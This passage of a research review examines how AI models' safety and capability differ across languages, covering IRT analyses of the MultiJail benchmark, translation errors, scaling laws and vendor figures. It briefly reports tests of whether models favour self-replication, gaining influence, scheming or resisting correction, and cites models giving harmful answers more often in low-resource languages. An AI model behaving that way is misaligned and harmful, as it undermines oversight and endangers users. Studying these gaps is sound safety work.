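The prompt-specific gap shows which requests a model handles unusually badly in a language, after allowing for the general effects of the model and the language. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than in English after allowing for the language difficulty. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

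Poor translation could have caused the gaps, so Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic measures. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation. Native speakers also rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66.

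Bad translations can still have a big effect on individual prompts. The average gap was 0.58 for the 40 worst translations and 0.13 for good ones. Six of the 50 largest gaps in the rated languages involved severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and "drugs" had become "medicine" in a question about selling them to children. In Chinese, a request about drugging someone's drink had become a question about secretly drinking it. The 1% figure is small mainly because such errors are rare. It also excludes any effect of consistently worse translations in a language, because the formula would count that as language difficulty.

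The mistranslated hot-wiring prompt also affects another of the study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest gaps were concentrated in physical crimes such as theft, and were smaller for abstract harms such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, the average was 4.02 for theft and 2.17 for discrimination. But this prompt alone accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Without it, the average for theft would be only about 2.1, so theft would no longer stand out. Translation may not be the whole explanation, because the Thai version of the prompt also had a very large gap and was not among the six severe mistranslations.

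Some well-translated prompts may lose their meaning in another culture. For example, a Bengali speaker may not recognise a request for someone's "SSN" as a request for an American identity number. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps. The study has no comparable figure for prompts with small gaps, so it's unclear whether mismatches are more common when the gap is extreme.

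Judge errors and tokenization explained little of the gaps. The three judges the researchers compared disagreed only slightly more often on prompts with larger gaps. The number of tokens in a translated prompt, relative to the English original, was almost uncorrelated with the prompt's gap (correlation of 0.011).

### How well the formula predicts new answers

If the terms capture something real, they should predict answers that the researchers didn't use to estimate them. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

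| Method | Random 20% of answers left out | A whole language left out | A whole model family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |
| Formula without prompt-specific gaps | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Average for each prompt in each language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Average for each model | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |

These are averages over repeated tests. Combining all the predictions from the first test gives the paper's headline AUC of 0.940.

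In the first column, including the prompt-specific gaps clearly improves the predictions, which is good evidence that the gaps are more than noise. The AUC of 0.875 for a new language shows that safer models and harder prompts tend to stay that way across languages, but it does not test the terms that describe language differences. With no answers in a language, researchers cannot estimate its difficulty, its prompt-specific gaps or the models' adjustments for it. They can predict only from what they have learned about the models and prompts in other languages, so the AUC is the same with and without the gaps.

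The comparison also slightly favors the formula, because none of the simpler methods used a prompt's average in the other languages, which would probably have been a stronger competitor. For a new model family, a simple table of averages beat the full formula.

### What "ability" means here

In item response theory, θ is usually called "ability". Zhang and colleagues use this word for a model's overall safety, not its general capability. A model that refused every request would have the highest possible θ, because all of MultiJail's prompts are supposed to be harmful.

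Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated a separate ability for each of eight safety benchmarks and found that models with high ability on two major tests of harmful requests tended to have low ability on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. If a model is less strict in Swahili, the formula will count it as less safe, even if it has only stopped refusing borderline requests.

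A single score for each model may also be too simple. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one type of harm usually refuse others, and that one underlying factor was over seven times as important as the next. On XSafety, that factor was only 3.3 times as important, barely above their minimum of 3. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors for their eight benchmarks, because one explained only 47% of the differences between models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models on HarmBench alone. Separate scores for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests predicted left-out answers better than a single score did. Differences between the tests probably account for part of the disagreement, since MultiJail consists mostly of short, direct requests.

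If safety has several dimensions, a single θ can create misleading gaps. For example, one model might be worse at refusing requests about weapons, but only in Thai. The formula would have to split this weakness between the model's general Thai adjustment and the gaps of individual weapons prompts, even though other models don't have this weakness.

### Why the terms do not correspond to causes

Neither the amount of pretraining text nor general capability appears in the formula, and nor does safety training. Any of them could affect several terms:

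| Problem | Where it would appear if all models have it | Where it would appear if one model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Little pretraining text in the language | Language difficulty | Model's adjustment |
| Poor understanding of the language | Language difficulty | Model's adjustment |
| Few safety examples in the language | Language difficulty | Model's adjustment |
| Not knowing a slang term in one prompt | Prompt-specific gap | Model's adjustment, slightly |
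| A mistranslated prompt | Prompt-specific gap | Not applicable |

The first three rows are identical, even though they represent the three causes a developer needs to tell apart. The formula can show that GPT models have a problem in Javanese that Grok models do not, or that one Bengali prompt needs a new translation. It can't show whether more text, better ability in Javanese or more safety examples would help.

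The list of problem prompts also depends on the reference language. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference and compared the 100 largest gaps each time. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.38, so two lists typically shared about 55 of their 100 items, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

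Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a language has no gaps when it is the reference. But a developer who could fix only 100 prompts would still choose quite different ones depending on the reference language. The ranking of models by overall safety changed less, with an average correlation of 0.88. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

### The same method for capability

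In *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation*, Lior, Frostig and colleagues (2026) used a similar method, Multilingual-IRT, to study capability. They applied it to 25 models' answers in 29 languages on *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a test with the same difficult reasoning questions in every language.

Two of its terms resemble those in the safety formula. One accounts for a question being harder in some languages, and the other for a model being better or worse in a language than its overall ability suggests. The method also splits discrimination into one part for content and one for language. Its error in predicting left-out answers was 11% to 16% lower than that of the best method based on average accuracy. The estimates also pointed to possible translation errors in all 28 languages other than English, and to questions that require knowledge of a particular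 culture.

Zhang and colleagues give each prompt the same discrimination in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested this kind of assumption on translated maths and knowledge questions, using about 100 models for each. The average correlation between languages was about 0.5 for question difficulty but only about 0.1 for discrimination. If safety prompts behave the same way, some of the prompt-specific gaps may reflect differences in discrimination.

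### Combining safety and capability

Joining the two methods would address one of the missing causes. Researchers could give the same models a safety test and a capability test in the same languages, and then divide each model's safety adjustment into two parts:

safety adjustment in L = k × (capability in L − capability in English) + remainder

Here k is the typical change in safety per unit of capability, estimated from all the models and languages. Suppose k is 0.4 and a model is 1.5 units less capable in Swahili than in English. If its safety adjustment is −0.9, then −0.6 (0.4 × −1.5) is associated with its lower capability, and −0.3 remains.

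The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* (2026) shows that a single statistical model can estimate both general reasoning and safety. It combined the results of 100 AI models on six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, without labelling which were which, and found two main dimensions that matched reasoning and safety. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a reasoning test, had a correlation of 0.97 with the first dimension but only −0.21 with the second. However, scores on BBQ, a social bias test that researchers usually count as a safety test, followed reasoning much more closely than safety. The study did not compare languages.

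A multilingual version would need many more than 16 models and would have to allow for an unsafe rate that rises and then falls as capability grows. It may also find little in languages that models know well, judging by the near-zero correlation in *XL-SafetyBench* after adjusting for model and language.

The remainder would still include any effect of text that does not pass through measured capability, so it would not equal the alignment component. Researchers could narrow down its sources by running both tests on the copies of Olmo 3 from each training stage and measuring how the remainder changes.

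## Whether gaps shrink or widen as models grow

Larger models make fewer mistakes in most languages. If they improve fastest in the languages where they are weakest, gaps between languages will shrink without special effort, and a developer could spend a limited budget on something else. If they improve fastest in English, the gaps will widen unless developers work on them directly.

### The relative scaling law

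In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) offer a simple way to tell which is happening. They start from an ordinary scaling law, which says that a model's error falls as a power of F, the amount of computation in its training:

error = α × F^(−β)

Here α sets the level of the error and β sets how fast it falls. To compare a language L with English, we divide one law by the other:

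error in L ÷ error in English = γ × F^(Δβ)

γ = α(L) ÷ α(English)

Δβ = β(English) − β(L)

If the error is higher in L and Δβ is negative, the model improves faster in L as it grows, and the ratio falls towards 1. If Δβ is positive, the model improves faster in English and the ratio grows. If Δβ is zero, the ratio stays the same at every model size.

Suppose a model has an error of 2.0 in English and 3.0 in L, with exponents of 0.10 and 0.08, so Δβ is 0.02. The table shows what happens if the developer uses 100 times as much compute.

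| Compute | Error in English | Error in L | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 100 times as much | 1.26 | 2.08 | 0.81 | 1.64 |

The difference between the two errors has shrunk, although their ratio has grown. L's error falls by a smaller percentage, but it started higher, so it still falls by more in absolute terms. In general, the difference shrinks as long as the ratio of the errors is larger than the ratio of the exponents, which is 0.10 ÷ 0.08 = 1.25 here. If L's error had started at 2.2, the difference would have grown from 0.20 to 0.26.

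Held and colleagues use the ratio because a small difference in error can still mean a large difference in usefulness once errors are low.

The size of the exponent matters as well as its sign. If the ratio starts at 1.5 and Δβ is −0.02, the gap is closing, but the two languages would become equal only after compute grew by a factor of about 600 million.

The exponent is useful for comparing languages because, when researchers measure error per byte of text, a language's byte premium changes the error by the same factor at every scale. This changes γ but not Δβ.

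The formula lets errors fall to zero, but text is never fully predictable, so other scaling laws, such as the one in ATLAS, include a minimum loss. Suppose the minimum is 1.0 in both languages, and the rest of the loss starts at 1.0 in English and 2.0 in L and falls with an exponent of 0.10 in both. With 100 times more compute, the total loss falls from 2.0 to 1.63 in English and from 3.0 to 2.26 in L, so the ratio between them falls from 1.5 to 1.39. The gap seems to be closing, even though the avoidable part of the loss is falling at the same rate in both languages.

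### Three tests on 255 models

To apply the law, Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three large collections of mostly English text. They used compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations and, for each budget, looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. These models are very small. By a common rule of thumb, the largest budget would train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens.

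The first test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Among models trained on one of the collections, Nemotron-CC, the loss started at 3.16 on humanities questions and 2.45 on science and engineering questions, a ratio of 1.29. At the top of the compute range, the estimated losses were 1.61 and 1.56, a ratio of 1.03, which corresponds to a Δβ of about −0.05. Gaps between subjects also shrank with the other two collections, although with one of them the humanities loss was still about 12% higher. Models this small are probably not much better than guessing on MMLU, so some of the convergence may come from learning what the questions and answers look like.

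The second test compared regional varieties of English, using written texts from the International Corpus of English. The models predicted American English best. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canadian English and stayed the same or narrowed very slightly for Singaporean English. It widened by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigerian English and by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English.

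As the models grew, they improved faster on the English of regions with more English speakers online. Across ten regions, the correlation was 0.82 for two of the text collections and 0.84 for the third. The three correlations are not independent, because they use the same regions and the same estimates of internet users. But the result fits the idea that the amount of text a group contributes affects how fast a model improves for that group. The number of English speakers online did not clearly predict how well the smallest models did, so a test at a single size could have missed the relationship.

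Held and colleagues also increased model size and training text separately. Larger models produced the same shifts between regions as before. Training a model of fixed size on more text improved its performance about equally for all regions and left the gaps unchanged. That model had only 40 million parameters, so it may have been too small to learn more about the rarer varieties.

The third test used questions from 154 datasets to measure the probability that models gave the answer a risky AI would give. As compute grew, answers that favoured self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely, while those that favoured scheming or resisting correction mostly stayed level or became less likely.

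However, all the probabilities were between about 49% and 53%, and a model that chose at random would be at 50%. The largest decline was 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. These results are weak evidence of how such models would behave, and even weaker evidence of how models would behave after safety training, which none of the 255 had.

None of the three tests compares different languages. The regional test is the closest, but Nigerian and American English share most of their words and grammar, so a model can apply nearly everything it learns from one to the other. Much less of what it learns from English applies to Yoruba. Yoruba also has so little text that developers training larger models soon have to repeat it, while they still have new English text to add. Gaps between languages could therefore widen faster than gaps between varieties of English. The scaling law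 for language families from He and colleagues gives slightly more reason for optimism, since it implies that having a small share of the training data raises a family's loss by the same factor at every model size.

### Larger and smaller models in many languages

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, tested models of different sizes directly in 17 languages. Their ten tasks include mathematics, programming and following instructions, and native speakers corrected most of the translations. They define the gap for a model on a task as:

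gap = average over the 16 other languages of max(English score − score in L, 0)

Huang and colleagues found that larger models had higher average scores on nearly every task. But when they compared two sizes from the same family, the larger model had the smaller gap between languages on only slightly more than half of the tasks in most families. In the Gemma 2 family, the 9-billion-parameter model had smaller gaps than the 27-billion-parameter one on most tasks. They conclude that size alone does not remove the differences between languages.

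This conclusion is reasonable, but a gap in percentage points can grow just because a test has become less impossible for the model. Suppose a model is always one unit of log-odds worse in L than in English:

| Model | English | L | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 |
| Medium | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 |
| Large | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |

The gap in accuracy grows and then shrinks as models improve, even though the disadvantage in language L stays constant on the log-odds scale. Some BenchMAX tasks were hard enough for this to matter. On programming problems, for instance, Gemma 2 averaged 16.6% at the smaller size and 24.6% at the larger one, so both models may be in the range where the gap grows.

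The formula also counts a language's gap as zero if the model does better in that language than in English, so random variation produces a positive gap even for a model that is equally good in every language. This makes a real improvement harder to detect.

Model size doesn't seem to change which languages lag behind. Huang and colleagues compared the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen2.5. Within each family, the languages ranked similarly at both sizes on most tasks, with correlations above 0.7. We would expect this if data largely determines the ranking, because models in the same family usually learn from similar data.

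Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues (2025) covered many more languages in *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance*. They tested three older model families, XGLM, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, at sizes from about 0.56 to 7.5 billion parameters. The models had to identify the topic of sentences in 204 languages and translate sentences into English. They called a language "seen" if the developers had listed it in the pretraining data. They then fitted a line to show how scores changed with model size.

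| Task and model | Slope, seen languages | Slope, unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Topics, no examples, XGLM | 0.0145 | 0.0071 |
| Topics, no examples, BLOOM | 0.0002 | −0.0038 |
| Topics, no examples, BLOOMZ | 0.0254 | 0.0126 |
| Topics, with examples, XGLM | 0.0294 | −0.0050 |
| Topics, with examples, BLOOM | 0.0561 | 0.0419 |
| Topics, with examples, BLOOMZ | 0.0718 | 0.0502 |
| Translation, no examples, XGLM | 0.0254 | 0.0041 |
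| Translation, no examples, BLOOM | 0.0101 | 0.0066 |
| Translation, with examples, XGLM | 0.0054 | 0.0028 |
| Translation, with examples, BLOOM | 0.0154 | 0.0098 |

In all ten comparisons, scores rose faster in the seen languages. On the topic task, the models were also better in those languages to begin with, so the gap widened both in points and as a ratio of errors. This is the clearest evidence that model size can increase inequality between languages.

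This evidence has limited relevance to current models. Many of the slopes are close to zero, and Pokharel and colleagues do not report whether the differences between them could be due to chance. The models are also small and several years old, and having no listed text in a language is an extreme case. Even then, related languages can help. The largest models classified topics in Asturian, which was not in their listed data, nearly as well as in Spanish (0.52 versus 0.56).

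### Newer generations

Users usually experience progress through new generations of models rather than larger versions of the same model. A new generation may have more parameters, but it also tends to have new pretraining data and different safety training. If a gap shrinks between generations, model size may have contributed little to the change.

Anthropic publishes figures that help separate the two. The current version of its *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's Global-MMLU score as a percentage of its English score, and an older version does the same for earlier models. Opus is the larger, more expensive tier and Sonnet the cheaper one, although Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts.

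| Language | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 97.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Bengali | 94.4% | 95.2% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Swahili | 87.1% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Yoruba | 76.4% | 78.9% | 93.6% | 96.3% |

Moving from Sonnet to Opus within a generation adds about 2.5 points in Yoruba, while moving to the newer generation adds about 17. Claude Haiku 5.5, from the smallest current tier, scores 87.0% in Yoruba, higher than Opus 4. The best current model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 98.5%.

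Model tier still matters within the current generation, since Haiku and Fable differ by 11.5 points in Yoruba but only 1.7 in Spanish. A new generation does not always narrow the gap with English. In Swahili, Sonnet 4 scored 87.1% of its English result, slightly less than the 89.2% for the earlier Sonnet 3.7.

The comparison between generations is rough. The older figures use a different translation of MMLU, and the newer ones come from models that could reason at maximum effort before answering. Anthropic also excludes questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer. These exclusions are at most 1.7% of the questions for any score, but that is more than Fable's 1.5% shortfall in Yoruba. But the exclusions and translations are unlikely to explain a 17-point improvement.

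Relative scores also tend to look better as models approach the maximum. Suppose an older model scores 90% in English and 88.2% in L, and a newer one scores 98% and 97%. L's relative score rises from 98% to 99%, but the ratio of its error rate to the English one also rises, from 1.18 to 1.5. Anthropic's tables do not include the English scores, so readers cannot tell whether this ratio has grown or shrunk.

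Later training can raise scores substantially without making a model larger. Huang and colleagues report that the average score for following instructions across 17 languages rose from 62.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 76.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. The newer Llama 3.3, which is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, scored 85.2%. The update therefore raised the score about two thirds as much as the nearly ninefold increase in parameters did.

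### How to decompose a change between two generations

Economists face a similar problem when a wage gap changes over time. The gap might narrow because the groups' schooling has become more similar, because schooling now affects wages less, or because employers treat the groups more equally. In a 1989 study of Black and white American men, James Smith and Finis Welch published a method for separating these explanations. It applies the usual wage decomposition in both years and then splits the change in each part.

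The same method works for two generations of a model. The earlier example had a safe rate of 0.10 + 1.00 × capability in English and 0.10 + 0.80 × capability in L. Suppose the new generation's lines are:

safe rate in English = 0.20 + 0.80 × capability

safe rate in L = 0.20 + 0.60 × capability

| Generation | Capability in English | Capability in L | Safe rate in English | Safe rate in L | Gap | Explained | Unexplained |
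|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| New | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With English as the reference, the gap has narrowed by 12 points, but the unexplained part has grown from 12 points to 17. A developer might conclude that the new safety training covers L less well. The Smith-Welch method shows that this is wrong:

| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect on the gap |
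|---|---|---|
| Capability in L catches up with English | 1.00 × (0.10 − 0.25) | −0.15 |
| Safety depends less on capability | (0.80 − 1.00) × 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Greater capability in L makes the old difference in slopes matter more | 0.20 × (0.85 − 0.60) | +0.05 |
| The difference in slopes changes | (0.20 − 0.20) × 0.85 | 0 |
| Total | | −0.12 |

At any level of capability, the new model is exactly as far behind in L as the old one was. The unexplained part of the gap grew only because the new model understands more of the L prompts, and the two lines are further apart at higher capability.

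As in other decompositions, some of the numbers depend on arbitrary choices. If we use the new English slope for the first row and the old capability gap for the second, the two effects become −0.12 and −0.05 instead of −0.15 and −0.02. The method also doesn't show why capability in L rose. To find out, researchers would need to compare versions of the new model that differ in only one respect, such as size or pretraining data.

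In 1991, Chinhui Juhn, Kevin Murphy and Brooks Pierce proposed a different method, which looked at where Black workers ranked in the wage distribution of white workers with similar measured characteristics. If wages become more unequal overall, a group that stays at the same place below the middle falls further behind in money. Juhn and colleagues argued that rising inequality helped explain why the wage gap between Black and white men narrowed more slowly in the 1980s.

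For a language model, the equivalent of wage inequality is how much safety varies between English prompts that the model understands equally well. Measuring this requires a continuous safety score, such as how much more likely the model is to give a safe answer than an unsafe one. Suppose prompts in L score on average half a standard deviation lower than equally well understood English prompts. If new training reduces the standard deviation of the English scores from 2.0 to 1.2 and L stays half a standard deviation behind, the gap falls from 1.0 to 0.6. Users of L would benefit even though L's position relative to the spread of English scores had not changed.

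This method assumes that the model does worse in L for the same reasons that some English prompts are harder than others. This assumption is less plausible for languages than for wages, because a bad translation or a missing word in L has no counterpart among the English prompts.

### Whether a smaller capability gap means a smaller safety gap

The capability gap between English and Yoruba has shrunk a lot in recent Claude models, but the safety gap may not have, because a more capable model is also better at answering harmful requests.

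Suppose that misunderstood requests get only useless answers, and that a model understands every request in English and gives harmful answers to 5% of them. In L, it understands 30% and gives harmful answers to 40% of those, so its harmful rate is 12%. A new version understands 90% of the requests in L:

| Harmful answers to understood requests in L | Harmful rate in L | Gap with English (points) |
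|---|---|---|
| 40%, as before | 36% | 31 |
| 13% | 12% | 7 |
| 5%, as in English | 4.5% | −0.5 |

The capability gap has shrunk from 70 points to 10 in every row. But the safety gap shrinks only if the share of harmful answers to understood requests falls below about 13%, a reduction of two thirds. Better comprehension alone may bring some of this reduction by helping English safety training carry over, but it may not be enough.

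In the web-page experiment by Nawal and colleagues, the closed models understood most requests in the lower-resource languages but still gave harmful answers more often than they did in English. A model can therefore have a large safety gap even when its capability gap is small.

The refusal experiment on 12 European languages comes closest to isolating the effect of model size, because it used the same safety data for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The table shows how many points higher the unsafe rate was in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones.

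| Languages in the safety data | Gap for the 8B model (points) | Gap for the 70B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| All twelve | 4.9 | 0.6 |

The larger model had the larger gap when safety training used only English examples, but the smaller gap when it used examples in every language. Part of the 8B model's advantage in the first row may be artificial, since it often answered in the wrong language. Even so, the effect of size on the gap seems to depend on which languages the safety training covers.

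Public figures for the leading commercial models are less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model in September 2026, reports that average accuracy on Global-MMLU across 42 languages rose slightly, from 93.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 94.0% for Fable 5.1. But when the models had no additional instructions, the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response fell from 96.94% to 94.67%, so the unsafe rate rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%.

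Anthropic grades these responses strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. In Anthropic's app, where the models also receive safety instructions, both versions gave harmless responses about 99.5% of the time. So a short set of instructions affected safety more than changing the model did.

Anthropic reports only combined safety figures for seven widely spoken languages, including English, Arabic and Hindi. If each language had the same number of prompts, an average unsafe rate of 5.3% could mean 5.3% in every language, or 1% in six of them and 31% in the seventh. The safety figures also leave out Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, which the capability figures cover.

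OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. An overall improvement could still widen the gap between languages if most of it occurred in English.

To test whether model size itself affects safety gaps between languages, researchers could give several sizes of one open model the same safety training, then measure comprehension and safety in each language. A relative scaling law would probably fit the share of harmful prompts that don't get a safe and relevant answer better than it would fit the unsafe rate, because the unsafe rate may not fall steadily as models grow.
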